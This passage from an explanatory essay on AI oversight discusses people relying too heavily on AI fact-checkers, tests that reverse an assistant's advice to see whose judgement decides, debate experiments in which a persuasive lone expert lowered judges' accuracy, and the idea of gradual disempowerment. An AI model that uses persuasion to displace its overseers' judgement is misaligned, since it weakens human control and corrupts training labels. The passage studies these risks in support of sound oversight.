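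In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied people fact-checking AI answers. An AI assistant improved their accuracy, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They judged better when it showed only search results and evidence.

These experiments mostly report how accurate the pair was, which leaves open whose judgement its verdict follows when the two disagree. Suppose a person and an assistant each assess 100 answers as right or wrong. They disagree about 20, and the assistant is correct in 15 of those. Two overseers handle the disagreements differently:

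| | Follows the assistant every time | Weighs each disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the assistant's verdict when it is correct (15 cases) | 15 | 12 |
| Rejects the assistant's verdict when it is wrong (5 cases) | 0 | 3 |
| Correct verdicts | 15 | 15 |

Their joint accuracy is identical. But if a developer trains a model on the first overseer's verdicts, the training data will include all the assistant's mistakes in these cases, labeled as human judgments. This is especially worrying if the assistant and the model in training are closely related, because they may make the same mistakes.

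A developer can test for this with the methods suggested for the housing office, by recording the person's verdict before she sees the assistant's and reversing the assistant's advice on a random sample. The test should use answers that experts have already established as right or wrong, and look only at cases where the person and the assistant disagree. If the final verdict nearly always changes with the advice, the assistant is making the judgment.

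In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues tested something close to reversing the advice. Judges answered questions about a story they had not read, with advice from an expert who had. The expert argued for the right answer only half the time, so a judge who always believed the expert would have scored 50 per cent. Judges scored 74 per cent with one expert and 84 per cent when two experts argued opposite sides. More skilled arguers made judges more accurate in the two-sided debates but less accurate when there was only one expert. This suggests that an adviser who is better at arguing can weaken human oversight when nobody argues the other side.

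All such tests face a serious difficulty because the assistant is meant to help with questions the person can't answer, where her first verdict may be little more than a guess. Following the assistant would then be sensible, as obeying the alert was for the dairy operator. But her influence would be close to zero, and calling the pair "human oversight" would be misleading even if its verdicts were excellent. Showing her evidence without a verdict is promising because it gives her something she can check.

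Jain and colleagues also tried a simpler arrangement, using the AI's rating where the AI was confident and the human's where it wasn't. This did better than using either alone. Under such a rule, the developer at least has a record of who gave each verdict. The person who sets the confidence threshold controls how many verdicts come from humans.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues raise a similar worry about whole societies. They argue that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI seizes power and no single step looks like a takeover.

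Institutions serve people partly because people vote, own things and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI can do this work more cheaply, each institution has a reason to replace people, and one that holds back may lose out to competitors. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to respond to them. These changes can also reinforce each other, for example if companies that employ hardly anyone use their wealth to influence the law.

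In the housing office, for example, clerks who think a new rule is cruel can object, work slowly or tell a newspaper. A program that replaced them would apply the rule to everyone on the first morning. Voters would still elect the council and the council would still make the rules, so formal authority would not change. But the council would no longer need the clerks' cooperation.

One objection is that people would still have their votes and property, and would also have capable AI working for them. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work, but politicians still court them. If the AI systems did what their users wanted, they could warn people that they were losing influence and help them organise to protect it.

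The example of pensioners is weaker than it seems, because they live in countries that depend on other people's work. Good advice may not be enough either. Every company in an industry could know that its customers would be better off if all the companies replaced people more slowly, and still be unable to slow down alone. But the objection shows that the outcome depends on whether people can coordinate, which Kulveit and colleagues accept is possible. They describe a mechanism, but nobody has yet measured how fast it works or whether it is stronger than the forces opposing it.

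A council could measure parts of it by recording each year how many objections from clerks and applicants changed a rule or a decision, and how many staff would have to refuse before a rule became unworkable. If both numbers fell while the office's accuracy rose, its performance reports would show only the gain in accuracy.
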